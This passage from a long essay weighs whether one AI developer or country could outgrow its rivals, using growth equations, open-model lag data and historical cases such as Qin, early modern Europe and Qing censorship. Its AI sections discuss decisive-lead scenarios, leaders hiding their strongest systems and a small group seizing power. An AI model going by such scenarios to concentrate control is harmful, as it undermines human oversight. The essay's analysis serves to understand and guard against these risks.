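| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.26 | 12 |

At *t* = 1 the leader's level becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being realistic somewhat earlier.

This result depends on the assumption that a developer's percentage growth rate rises with its level. Every doubling takes equally long under the first equation, but under the second each takes half as long as the one before, and the leader always reaches the faster doublings first. If progress instead gets harder, so that growth follows the square root of *x*, the gap shrinks to less than 2 percent by *t* = 10.

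A lead grows only if improvement feeds on itself and others cannot share in it. Suppose the follower can use everything the leader discovers, so that its percentage growth rate depends on the leader's level instead of its own. Progress is then just as explosive, but the leader's level stays at 1.11 times the follower's.

The follower in the table stays 0.11 time units behind the leader throughout. The leader reaches level 10 at *t* = 0.90 and the follower at 1.01; the leader reaches 100 at 0.99 and the follower at 1.10. As growth speeds up, however, the leader can do more during that delay. A developer 93 days ahead has an advantage of about 19 percent if capability doubles every year, eightfold if it doubles every month, and roughly ten-thousandfold if it doubles every week. If growth hits a ceiling, the follower reaches it soon after the leader, so a lead of this kind is decisive only if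 its holder uses it before the follower catches up.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the squared equation to national economies. With AGI, a country could invest output in making more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. The paper starts from the assumption that AGI would greatly speed up growth, which is controversial because most economists do not expect it to. If the assumption is right, the biggest economy seems bound to become nearly the whole world economy without invading anyone.

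Trade complicates this because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. If the United States began with its present quarter of world output, the rest of the world, trading together, could outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

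Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. A country that expects to double its output at least once a year might accept the loss, because it would recover quickly. Members of a winning bloc would have to worry that a majority of them might later cut off the rest. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or enforceable commitments could calm that fear.

Forethought's most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries would copy its technology. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering one, and imitation is why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. To prevent copying, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling AI abroad. Those companies would lose enormous profits, because most of the world's factories, machines and workers are elsewhere.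 If they did sell abroad, American AI might, for example, teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks this is most likely if America and its allies tried to leave authoritarian countries behind, though a small group that had seized power might also attempt it.

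A LessWrong reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes this. The reader argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets, so rivals will have nobody to recruit as a spy or hire away. The reader thinks even a small country could win with a head start of years, or maybe months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a serious point because, historically, copying has happened through people moving, talking and selling things. But the argument holds only if the leader can secure its AI systems against theft and leaks.

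A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company gains a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If rivals catch up in nine months, the company must double its physical capital every month to overtake them (1 trillion × 2⁹ = 512 trillion). Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after AGI. According to a later note to the essay, monthly doubling is more plausible after explosive progress in AI software. The company's government would also have to refrain from intervening.

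### Can followers keep up?

By the public measures of late 2026, the followers are a few months behind. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days. It was 64 days when the model's weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown because no better open-weight model has been released since. The lags of other open-weight models at release show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

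The research group Epoch AI estimates, using its own index of general ability, that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two OpenAI models released in March and April. That put it six to seven months behind, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has stayed about the same since.

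The gaps between the leading companies are even smaller. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index with 169 points, and Google had 166. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that by 11 November a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had put Anthropic alone in first place with 174. On Artificial Analysis' index, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on its launch day, 23 October, with 55 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for the best models from OpenAI and Google (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A single release can reorder the ranking, so the field is unlike China after 284 BC.

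These numbers probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks after DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers may be training on material that resembles the public tests, or choosing their models with those tests in mind. Raschka's count leaves out unreleased models, which could add to the gap. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a follower that looks three months behind is six months behind.

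Part of the catching up comes from distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models.

American controls on chip exports work in the opposite direction. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China's developers have stayed close to their American rivals despite this gap in AI's main physical input. Reuters observes that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because a developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to reach a similar level.

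But developers can distil a leader's best models only while the leader sells access to them. If the leaders kept their strongest systems for their own research, the developers who are 93 days behind today could fall much further behind, and their lack of computing power would matter more.

### Would rivals combine in time?

Rival developers and their governments have some means of resisting a leader. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought suggests that other countries could obtain a copy of the leading model by threatening war or withholding components essential for making chips. Such threats would be less effective against a coalition, which would have more military power and might include the entire chip supply chain. This complicates the case for a joint democratic project, which Forethought supports, because adding countries creates more checks inside the project but leaves fewer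 potential opponents outside it.

Countries other than the United States and China have the problem Qin's neighbours had. They must decide which of two powers is the greater danger, and by the time this is obvious they may have no leverage. In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson advises allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to use the leverage they have because the United States needs them to beat China. This works only while the result of that contest is in doubt, because the United States has less reason to give them anything in return once it no longer needs their help.

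A leader could also make separate deals. Forethought recommends that an AGI project give outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, since frightened governments might otherwise steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. This is a sensible way to avoid war, but it would also weaken any coalition against the project, much as Qin's offer of land to Chu weakened the coalition against Qin. The outsiders would also need a way to enforce the promises after the project had become more powerful than they were, which Chu did not have when it dealt with Qin.

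The largest difference between these historical rivalries and one over frontier AI is how much time rivals have to respond. Qin's enemies had 37 years between when it became the obvious threat and their last real chance to stop it. Napoleon's enemies lost several wars before they won. An intelligence explosion might leave the leader's rivals months to respond, and the leader's best systems would be hidden from them for part of that time.

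### How stable is the present arrangement?

If AI keeps improving at about its present pace, divided control looks fairly stable. Followers copy within months, several companies are within a few points of one another, and a three-month lead is not enough to dominate the others. This forecast is much less certain if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI. Gains would then accumulate faster, coalitions would have less time to form, and copying might become harder at the same time. The American companies' independence is also less secure than that of the two countries, because Washington could merge the companies or take one over whenever it chose.

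A growing gap on public rankings would be a late and unreliable sign that the rivalry is tipping toward one winner. Better signs would come from inside the companies: how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly each generation of models speeds up the next, and how long the best model is used internally before anyone else can buy it. A company that stopped selling its strongest models while continuing to build them would be giving up revenue, and outsiders should ask what it was getting in return. Among governments, the sign would be a country that supplies essential chipmaking equipment giving up its power to refuse. One such country is the Netherlands, home to ASML, whose machines nobody else can yet replace.

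## Did political division make Europe more inventive?

Rivalry among several powers is worth preserving only if it does some good, and the benefit historians cite most often is invention. Division could have encouraged invention because rulers competed for talented people, many separate courts could each take a risk on an unusual idea, wars created demand for new weapons, and scholars in different countries learned from one another. Each of these depends on different conditions, so Europe may have benefited from only some of them, and AI development may too.

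### Patrons, gambles and wars

A ruler who wanted an astronomer or an engineer had to outbid other rulers. In 1610 Galileo, who was teaching at Padua in Venetian territory, named Jupiter's moons after the Medici family, and they gave him a better post in Florence. This kind of competition rewards talented people only if they can move and rulers want their skills.

Having many rulers also meant many separate decisions. If each of *n* rulers independently has a probability *p* of backing an unlikely project, the chance that at least one of them does so is

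$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p*, the chance that a ruler backs a project, is 10 percent, a lone emperor backs it 10 percent of the time, while at least one of ten rulers backs it 65 percent of the time. Columbus is the standard example. Portugal's king refused him and a Spanish commission advised against him. The experts were right to object, since he thought the Earth was much smaller than it is, but Spain funded him anyway and he reached a continent that none of them knew existed. The formula also applies to projects that nobody should attempt, and the people of the Americas suffered greatly from this one. It assumes that the rulers decide independently, so ten rulers who consult the same advisers may be little more likely to back a project than one.

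Scheidel treats the Ming dynasty's ocean voyages as the opposite case. In Koyama's summary of his argument, the court spent enormous sums on the voyages for no material return, then quickly stopped them when its politics changed.

War gave rulers an urgent reason to pay for better ships, guns and fortifications, though it caused terrible suffering. But China was often at war too, so war explains less of the contrast with Europe than one might expect. Koyama cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who doubts that competition among states can explain the military gap between the two regions before the Qing dynasty imposed peace in 1683. Andrade accepts, however, that such competition drove military innovation wherever it occurred.

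### Mokyr's market for ideas

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, attributes Europe's inventiveness largely to its community of scholars. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he describes a *market for ideas* in which thinkers competed for patrons and followers across Europe's borders. Their main reward was reputation, which could lead to a university chair or a pension at court. A scholar published a discovery, others tried to refute it, and whoever turned out to be right first got the credit. Scholars therefore had a personal interest in publishing, which made their discoveries available to everyone else. They called their network the Republic of Letters, and it relied on printing, postal services and a common language, Latin.

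In Mokyr's account, Europe's inventiveness depended on both political division and intellectual unity. If twenty states each have fifty people who can judge a work on optics, and the states are cut off from one another, an author has fifty readers and one court to please. In a single empire, the author has a thousand readers but still one court. In a divided continent with a common scholarly language, the author has a thousand readers and twenty courts they could try to please. Division also made it hard for opponents of a new idea to suppress it everywhere.

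China also had this combination during the Warring States period. Philosophers moved among many courts and shared a written culture, but no industrial revolution followed. Mokyr gives a large role to a belief that developed later in Europe, that people could use systematic knowledge of nature to improve their lives.

### How much division is best?

Jared Diamond used the end of China's ocean voyages to illustrate the risks of unity, but he also thought a region could be too divided. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, he suggested that technology may have advanced fastest in moderately connected regions, with China too unified, India too fragmented, and Europe in between. In a 1999 talk, *How to Get Rich*, he called this the principle of optimal fragmentation and extended it to business, arguing that the best arrangement is a number of groups that compete but talk freely to one another. He contrasted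 the open technology companies of Silicon Valley with the more secretive ones along Route 128 near Boston, and he praised Microsoft for dividing itself into small units with considerable freedom.

The principle is plausible but hard to test. Three regions are too few to establish how inventiveness varies with fragmentation, and without an independent measure of fragmentation, whichever region did best can be labelled "intermediate". There is some better evidence that very small states struggle to defend themselves. Koyama points out that the city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy were prosperous, and by one estimate Britain did not overtake the income per person of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. But the city-states' wealth attracted powerful neighbours, and they could not keep up with the cost of defence. He suggests that Europe's lasting system of medium-sized states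 was new.

Microsoft's example matters for AI because it shows that a single organisation can be divided internally, so the number of separate owners is a poor guide to the number of separate ideas.

### Counting China's inventions

China's own history offers a test, since it was sometimes united and sometimes divided. Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, tried this test in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology. His main source was the survey of Chinese science begun by the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham, which some forty assistants spent six years digitising. Jesus College, Cambridge's report on one of his lectures, also titled *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), says the database has 10,350 equally weighted entries from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD. Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams* defines his index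 as the number of inventions in a dynasty per million people.

SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023), an account of a talk Huang gave at Stanford, lists three eras:

| Inventiveness in Huang's data | Chinese politics at the time |
|---|---|
| Peak, 4th century BC to 6th century AD | Warring States, then about four centuries of mostly united rule under the Qin and Han, then mostly division |
| First decline, 6th to 13th century | Sui, Tang and Song dynasties, with a break in the tenth century |
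| Second decline, 13th to 20th century | Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties |

Within the first era, China was most inventive between the fall of the Han in 220 and the Sui reunification. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang calls this China's "European moment", when states fought, governments kept changing and talented people moved around. Later Chinese writers also referred to texts from this period more than to any others. Huang dates the decline about a thousand years earlier than most historians do.

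Huang's index divides inventions by population, which causes two problems. The population figures are least reliable for the period that scores highest. Officials counted about 56 million people in 157 but only 16 million in 280, mainly because the collapsing state had lost track of people. Huang uses historians' corrected estimates, but if those are still too low, the index is too high. The index can also fall while invention speeds up. If 50 million people produce 100 inventions in one century and 100 million produce 150 in the next, the index drops from 2 inventions per million people to 1.5. The total matters more for technological progress, because any number of people can use the same idea.

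Huang blames the civil service examination, which the Sui turned into a regular system, more than he blames unity. Ambitious families spent years on a narrow set of texts, and the state absorbed the people who passed. The effects of the exams and of lasting reunification are hard to separate because the two arrived together. The fifty-odd years of division after the Tang collapsed in 907 provide a small test, and Huang admits in The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* that invention did not surge then. The period may have been too short. He also suggests that Chinese thought had by then become too uniform for division to help. If he is right, variety of ideas matters more than the number of governments.

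Kaiser Kuo, who interviewed Huang for The China Project, proposed that war, rather than division itself, made the divided centuries inventive. Huang replied that war creates a demand for inventions but does not supply them. He planned to separate military from civilian inventions, which would be a good test, because if the divided centuries were just as inventive in farming and mathematics, war could not be the whole explanation.

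### The Song counterexample

The Song dynasty is the most difficult case for the view that unity stifles invention. Under the Song, Chinese people printed books with movable type, made gunpowder weapons and navigated by compass. Huang concedes in ChinaTalk that the Song challenges his thesis, but he argues that the divided centuries before the Sui were still more inventive when he gives major inventions more weight. He credits the Song with inventing gunpowder and printing, though historians usually trace both to the Tang, which was also a unified dynasty.

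Income estimates do not fit his timing either. *Two Millennia of Chinese Economic Growth* (2025) estimates output per person, in 1990 dollars, at $380 in 220 BC and at a peak of $1,430 in AD 1000, four centuries after the exams began. It then declined unevenly to about $550 by the early twentieth century. These figures are rough, but the discrepancy is large. Division may have been better at producing inventions and unity at spreading them, in which case incomes might have peaked long after inventiveness did.

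Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, tried to measure innovation more directly. They estimated how fast output per person grew and subtracted the part that increases in capital, education and land per person could explain. The remainder is the growth of *total factor productivity*, or how efficiently people used what they had. If output per person grew by 1 percent a year and the extra inputs explain 0.4 percentage points, productivity grew by 0.6 percent. This remainder also captures better organisation, new markets and errors in the data, as well as new technology. The errors could be large for China, where the economists had to use the number of book titles to stand in for education and assume that capital grew in step with output.

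On their estimates, productivity in China rose under the Northern Song (960–1127). The region around the capital, Kaifeng, was then probably the richest in the world, and its income per person was more than double Britain's. Productivity mostly fell under the Ming and Qing. Britain and the Netherlands had several long bursts of growth, and the leading regions of Europe moved permanently ahead of China's around 1700. Most of Europe did not share in this growth, even though it was just as divided.

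So a large unified state could be highly inventive for a century and a half. How unified Song China was is debatable, because it faced powerful northern rivals throughout and never had the security of the later Qing. Koyama classes the Song period as what the sociologist Jack Goldstone calls an *efflorescence*, a burst of prosperity based on trade and cities that does not turn into continuous growth.

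### Evidence from European cities

No comparable count exists for a unified Europe, but economists can compare cities within the divided one. *How the medium shapes the message* (2015) examined 82 cities that adopted printing. Because lively cities probably attracted printers, the study used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up his press, to isolate differences in timing unrelated to local talent. For each year that a city waited for its first press, its first famous scientist and first famous artist were each born about 13 years later. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of roughly 1 to 25 years. Printing had no detectable effect on the births of political leaders, which suggests that it did more than make everyone in a city better known.

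Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini matched thousands of notable Europeans born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries with the histories of their cities. They found that creative people tended to cluster in a city after it adopted institutions that protected economic and political freedom, and that population growth did not precede these clusters.

Both studies support the parts of Mokyr's account about cheap communication and local freedom. Neither can show whether having many states mattered, because both cover only cities in politically divided Europe.

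### Coal, colonies and peace

Some historians think geography and luck contributed more to the Great Divergence than invention did. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the Yangzi Delta was about as developed as England until nearly 1800, and that England escaped its shortage of land thanks to coal and colonies. English coal lay close to towns and water transport, and its flooded mines gave people a reason to build steam engines for pumping. Much of China's coal was in the dry north-west, far from the delta. Pomeranz estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken some 23 million acres of pasture.

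According to Koyama, Scheidel replies that the colonies themselves resulted from division, because competition between states pushed Europeans overseas and city-states like Genoa supplied much of the expertise. This is a reasonable answer about colonies, but it does not explain where the coal was. Pomeranz has since accepted that the gap opened in the eighteenth century.

Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong go further in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011), arguing that for centuries the Chinese empire was better for the economy than Europe's division, because it kept the peace over a huge market and taxed lightly. Chinese workshops could operate safely in the countryside, where food and labour were cheap. European manufacturers sheltered from war behind city walls, where wages were higher and capital was easier to borrow, so they had more reason to save labour with machines. In their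 view, Europe's machines were a by-product of its wars, and nobody at the time would have chosen division for the sake of growth.

Avner Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini offered another explanation in their 2025 book *Two Paths to Prosperity*. In both China and Europe, people had to organise education, insurance and dispute settlement without much help from the state. According to a summary by Stanford's CDDRL, the Chinese increasingly relied on clans, while Europeans, whose kinship ties were weaker, formed guilds, universities and self-governing towns with non-relatives. Greif and his co-authors think that clans helped autocracy to consolidate and held back innovation, while the European bodies prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution. Gaddo (2026), reviewing the book, emphasises how early they date the split. This need not conflict with incomes diverging around 1700, because institutions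 can differ for centuries before incomes do.

The Common Reader's *Why Europe got rich, and China didn't* makes light taxation look less attractive than Rosenthal and Wong's account does. It reports that the Chinese state's revenue eventually fell below 2 percent of national output, and that by 1850 China's income per person was a fifth of Britain's.

Mokyr's emphasis is the same in both books. He says in Bocconi's *Why Europe and China Took Different Paths* that innovation needs an environment where ideas can compete and survive "even when they annoy the powerful". In the later book, much of that environment lies within states as well as between them. A continent of many kingdoms might have invented little without independent universities, and a large country with them might do well, as the modern United States has.

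Koyama, who believes that division was important, admits that nobody can yet say how much it mattered. The Chinese counts and the European case studies make it likely that division helped, mainly by preserving a variety of ideas. They do not show that division alone was enough, or that unity always prevents invention.

### Does AI still need explorers?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, draws a similar lesson from the twentieth century. He thinks central coordination works well when a country is catching up, because planners know what to build, but that at the frontier nobody knows, so it is better for many people to try different things. The Soviet Union put the first man in space, but it ran Zelenograd, its answer to Silicon Valley, from government offices in Moscow and missed the computer revolution. Japanese carmakers coordinated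 closely with their suppliers, and by 1980 their workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. The same habits left Japan behind when innovation shifted to software. American regulators had opened that field to competition by making IBM sell its software separately and by breaking up the telephone monopoly AT&T.

Frey applied this to AI, citing results from ARC, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent, while a leaner method that searched for small programs to solve each puzzle scored over 20 percent. He inferred that bigger models would not be enough and that breakthroughs would come from a wider range of experiments.

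The ARC benchmark no longer supports Frey's argument, because later models from the large companies have scored far above 5 percent. Developers achieved this not only by making models larger but also by training them to reason at length before answering. Frey was right that progress needed new methods, but very large companies found them.

His distinction between catching up and exploring still holds, and it is the right one to apply to a merger. A central project would suit AGI if it mainly needs more computing power and steady engineering, but if it needs new ideas, several independent developers are more likely to find them. The record so far is mixed. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI committed most heavily to making it bigger. If Google had been the only developer, that might have happened years later. However,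 once the approach worked, every major developer copied it. Five companies pursuing the same approach, like ten rulers with the same advisers, are unlikely to explore many different ideas.

AI also has less of a Republic of Letters than it used to. Google published the transformer, which let its competitors use it, but the leading American companies now keep most of their training methods secret. Ideas still spread through employees who change jobs, models that anyone can download, and distillation. Frey worries about contracts that stop employees from joining a rival, although California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most of them.

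### Would merging the companies speed AI up?

A merger would pool computing power at once, while any loss of variety would take time to show. Suppose five companies of equal size merge and can train a model with five times as much computing power as each could alone. If the largest training runs normally grow fourfold a year, the merger gives them a head start of about 14 months. Suppose also that the merged project makes only three-quarters as much progress each year as the separate companies would have, because approvals take longer and managers drop approaches that a rival would have kept pursuing. The separate companies would overtake it after a little over four and a half years. If the merged project's progress were only 10 percent slower, overtaking it would take more than eleven years.

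These numbers are invented, and progress does not depend only on the size of the largest training run. Still, if AGI is only a few years away, a merger would probably bring it sooner, unless the new management is very bad or deliberately slow. Lost variety is a greater concern if AGI is not expected until 2040. The head start would be smaller if one company already owned much of the computing power. A company with 40 percent of the total would gain only eight months by absorbing the rest.

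A well-run project could deliberately keep some variety. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium as an alternative. Huang cites the project to argue that government money and diversity of thought work best together, and he notes that many of its scientists were there because Hitler had driven them out of Europe. A merged AI project could also set up competing teams, but one director would set all their budgets, and a team with an unpopular idea could not take it elsewhere.

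### Would faster progress be good?

Faster progress in AI may leave people less time to prepare for it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, made an extreme version of this argument in 2025, suggesting that imperial China had perhaps been on the right path by accident. In Dai's account, China did little to encourage new technology but did not stop it altogether, and its central government kept the culture from drifting. If Europe had not "jumped the gun" with the Industrial Revolution, people might have reached AI much later and been wiser by then. Dai also speculated that China's civil service exams were slowly raising human intelligence, because the men who passed became rich and had more surviving children.

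The part about intelligence is the weakest. When a commenter asked where the idea came from, Dai gave an argument but no data. Huang and his colleague Clair Yang tested whether having a father or grandfather in office improved a candidate's marks, and found no effect in the two anonymous rounds of the exam (details in ChinaTalk). If the exams had been selecting strongly for an inherited ability, officials' sons and grandsons should have done better. This evidence is not conclusive, because the candidates were already a select group.

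Other replies were about politics. One reader asked why a ruler without rivals would allow any progress at all, and predicted a world like North Korea. Dai agreed that it would be somewhat like that, but less extreme, because an emperor was supposed to improve his subjects' lives, which made it awkward to ban useful things, and a government with no foreign ideas to keep out could be milder. Another reader thought the real difference was secure property, since Gutenberg could borrow money to develop an unproven machine, while Chinese merchants could lose everything to an official. A third objected that China had been divided or under foreign rule for such long periods that there was no single "Chinese civilisation" to be on a path. Dai replied that what mattered was the repeated return to central rule.

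Even without the claims about intelligence, a delay in building AI could be useful, depending on what people did with the extra time. Dai pointed out that a central government that values stability has a strong incentive to stifle philosophy too. If AI took 300 more years to build, but the government forbade people to think about minds and values during that time, the world might be no better prepared.

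It therefore helps to separate innovation in *capabilities*, which makes AI systems able to do more, from innovation in *safety*, which makes them easier to understand and control. Trying a variety of approaches should help with both, and perhaps more with safety, where nobody yet knows which methods will work on much more capable systems. But rivals fund whatever helps them win, as Europe's princes did when they bought cannon because their neighbours had them. An AI company earns more from a more capable model than from a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. The two kinds of innovation overlap, though, since a monitor that catches an AI agent's mistakes makes the agent both safer and easier to sell.

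Even if rivalry sped up safety and capabilities research equally, legislatures, courts and treaty negotiators would not work any faster, so they would have more trouble keeping up. Safety research is also easier to share than capabilities research, because a company loses little when a competitor's models become less dangerous. Without merging, developers could publish their safety methods as freely as scholars in the Republic of Letters published their discoveries, and still compete on everything else. They would have to accept that some safety methods also help a rival's sales.

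## Is dissent harder to suppress when power is divided?

A government can enforce a ban only where its officials have authority. A writer banned by one of many governments can move across a border, or stay at home and send the manuscript abroad. These options disappear if a single government rules everywhere the writer could live or publish, and forbidden ideas then have to be kept hidden.

In 1681 Louis XIV closed the Protestant academy at Sedan, and Pierre Bayle, who taught there, moved to Rotterdam. There he attacked religious persecution and compiled a sceptical dictionary that sold all over Europe. *The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue, 2015) lists him with Descartes, Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau among the thinkers who had to flee. After Galileo's trial in 1633, the Inquisition confined him to his house near Florence and forbade the printing of his works, but a Dutch firm in Leiden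 published his last great book in 1638.

Leaving did not always protect dissenters or their families. The French authorities could not reach Bayle, so they arrested his brother, who died in prison. Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553 and went to Protestant Geneva, which burned him that autumn. Venice arrested the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1592 and handed him over to Rome, where he died at the stake. A dissenter needed a refuge whose rulers could tolerate the idea and could safely refuse when a neighbour wanted the person back. A refuge could quickly lose either condition. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano) reports that Venetian printers faced hardly any censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power changed the republic's relations with the pope.

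A determined state could also suppress dissent inside its own territory. Spain required a licence to print or import books from 1502, and its Inquisition was pursuing heretics long before it issued a list of forbidden books. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, found that Spanish presses printed at most one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period. Smuggling in foreign editions also got harder. Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* describes two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well but could not get round the tighter controls of the late 1550s.

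### What China's emperors banned

According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, the First Emperor of Qin ordered the burning in 213 BC of the histories of every state except Qin, along with private copies of the *Odes*, the *Documents* and the philosophers. The order spared works on medicine, divination and farming, and the court's own scholars could keep their copies. Popular accounts of Chinese censorship usually begin with this episode, but they describe it as the burning of all books. Sima Qian adds that the emperor killed more than 460 scholars the next year, by tradition burying them alive. Many historians doubt that story, because Sima Qian served the dynasty that replaced Qin, and some of the victims may have been alchemists who had promised the emperor immortality.

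The ban applied throughout the empire until the Han repealed it in 191 BC, soon after the Qin dynasty fell. By then rebels had burned the Qin capital, probably destroying many of the court's copies. Sima Qian noticed that the *Odes* and the *Documents* reappeared because many families had hidden them, while the other states' histories were lost because only royal archives had held them. Before 221 BC no king could have burned his rivals' archives.

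The end of Zheng He's voyages is a poor example of censorship. This Ming admiral led seven huge expeditions into the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, and then the court stopped paying for them. Historians disagree about whether the main reason was the cost, the Mongol threat to Beijing, or the civil officials' dislike of the eunuchs who ran the fleet. The ships probably rotted. In the popular story an emperor burned them and closed China to the sea, but no record from the time describes such a fire, and the dynasty's founder had already banned private overseas trade in 1371. Smugglers on the southern coast evaded the ban until the government relaxed it in 1567. Later writers tell of an official who hid or burned the voyages' records in the 1470s to prevent another expedition, but historians disagree about whether he did. Unity mattered because China had no second court to hire the admirals,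 as Spain later hired Columbus after Portugal refused him.

The Qing literary inquisitions come closest to a ban on thought. The Qing emperors were Manchus, whose armies had taken Beijing in 1644, and they knew that many educated Chinese considered them barbarians. Koyama and Xue used a Chinese compilation of 88 cases from 1661 to 1788. The offences included criticising the dynasty, praising the one before it, writing an emperor's name in full, and owning a suspect book or failing to report one. The emperor decided what was subversive, and the definition kept changing. From the 1720s accusers could stay anonymous, and scholars began denouncing one another over old grudges. The state executed Wang Xihou, who compiled a dictionary, for printing the names of Confucius and the early Qing emperors in full, and arrested 21 of his relatives. Another writer, Lü Liuliang, had been dead for 45 years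 when a reader of his books tried to persuade a provincial governor to rebel, and the state punished Lü's descendants.

In principle this reached every province. During a great search for books in the 1770s and 1780s, officials suppressed more than 2,000 works by the usual estimates. But 88 cases in 127 years is few for so large a country, and the same emperors employed hundreds of scholars on dictionaries and anthologies. Historians dispute how frightened everyone else was. One argued that the inquisitions caused no notable outcry and that a leading intellectual even approved. Koyama and Xue reply that successful repression would produce silence. Indifference would too, so the lack of outcry is weak evidence for either view.

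A few people and books did get out of China. The scholar Zhu Shunshui, who had fought the Manchu conquest, settled in Japan and became an adviser to one of its great lords. Song Yingxing's illustrated encyclopedia of technology, published in 1637, became so rare in Qing China that Chinese scholars in the 1920s had to reprint it from a Japanese edition. Censorship may not have been the reason it disappeared, but the foreign edition still preserved it. Japan was only one refuge, though, and it lay across a sea, had a different spoken language and admitted few foreigners, while Bayle could choose among several refuges.

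### What the inquisitions cost

Koyama and Xue tested whether persecution discouraged people from studying. They took 1,898 officials who had entered government through the examinations and counted how many came from each province and prefecture in each decade. They then compared how the counts changed in places where someone had fallen victim to an inquisition and in places where nobody had, a method called difference-in-differences. If an affected prefecture went from three new officials per decade to two, while similar prefectures went from three to three and a half, the estimated effect would be a loss of one and a half officials per decade.

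An affected province produced about 3.5 fewer officials per decade, compared with an average of about six. The estimate ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, depending on what else the economists controlled for. Among 71 closely matched prefectures, the loss was 0.27 per decade, or about one official every 37 years. That result is weak because, if persecution had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. It has some support, since the two groups of prefectures followed similar trends before the inquisitions, and the economists found no effect when they analyzed the data as if each inquisition had happened 10 to 40 years earlier.

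Examination quotas make the prefecture figure harder to interpret. From 1712 each province had its own share of the highest degrees, so when candidates in one prefecture gave up, candidates in neighbouring prefectures could take their places. Comparing the prefectures would then exaggerate the loss. The comparison can also understate the loss, because scholars in untouched prefectures had reason to be afraid too, and this method cannot detect fear that spread evenly across the empire.

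Koyama and Xue also looked for lasting damage. Candidates often taught school while they prepared for the next examination, so fewer candidates could have meant fewer teachers. In the 1982 census, illiteracy among people aged 80 or over was between 2.25 and 4 percentage points higher in the affected prefectures. The economists also report this as a 69 percent increase in the probability of being illiterate, but that would be right only if about 5 percent of these people were illiterate to begin with, and most Chinese born before 1902 could not read. The percentage points are therefore the figure to use. For the cases to explain even that gap, their effect must have lasted for about a century after the last one, through the Taiping civil war. A later version of the research, *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama 2019), found that the number of local charities fell by 38 percent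 in affected prefectures and that people there trust others less today.

This is reasonable evidence that persecution did harm, but it cannot show that a divided China would have persecuted less, because all the places compared belonged to one empire.

### Censorship across borders

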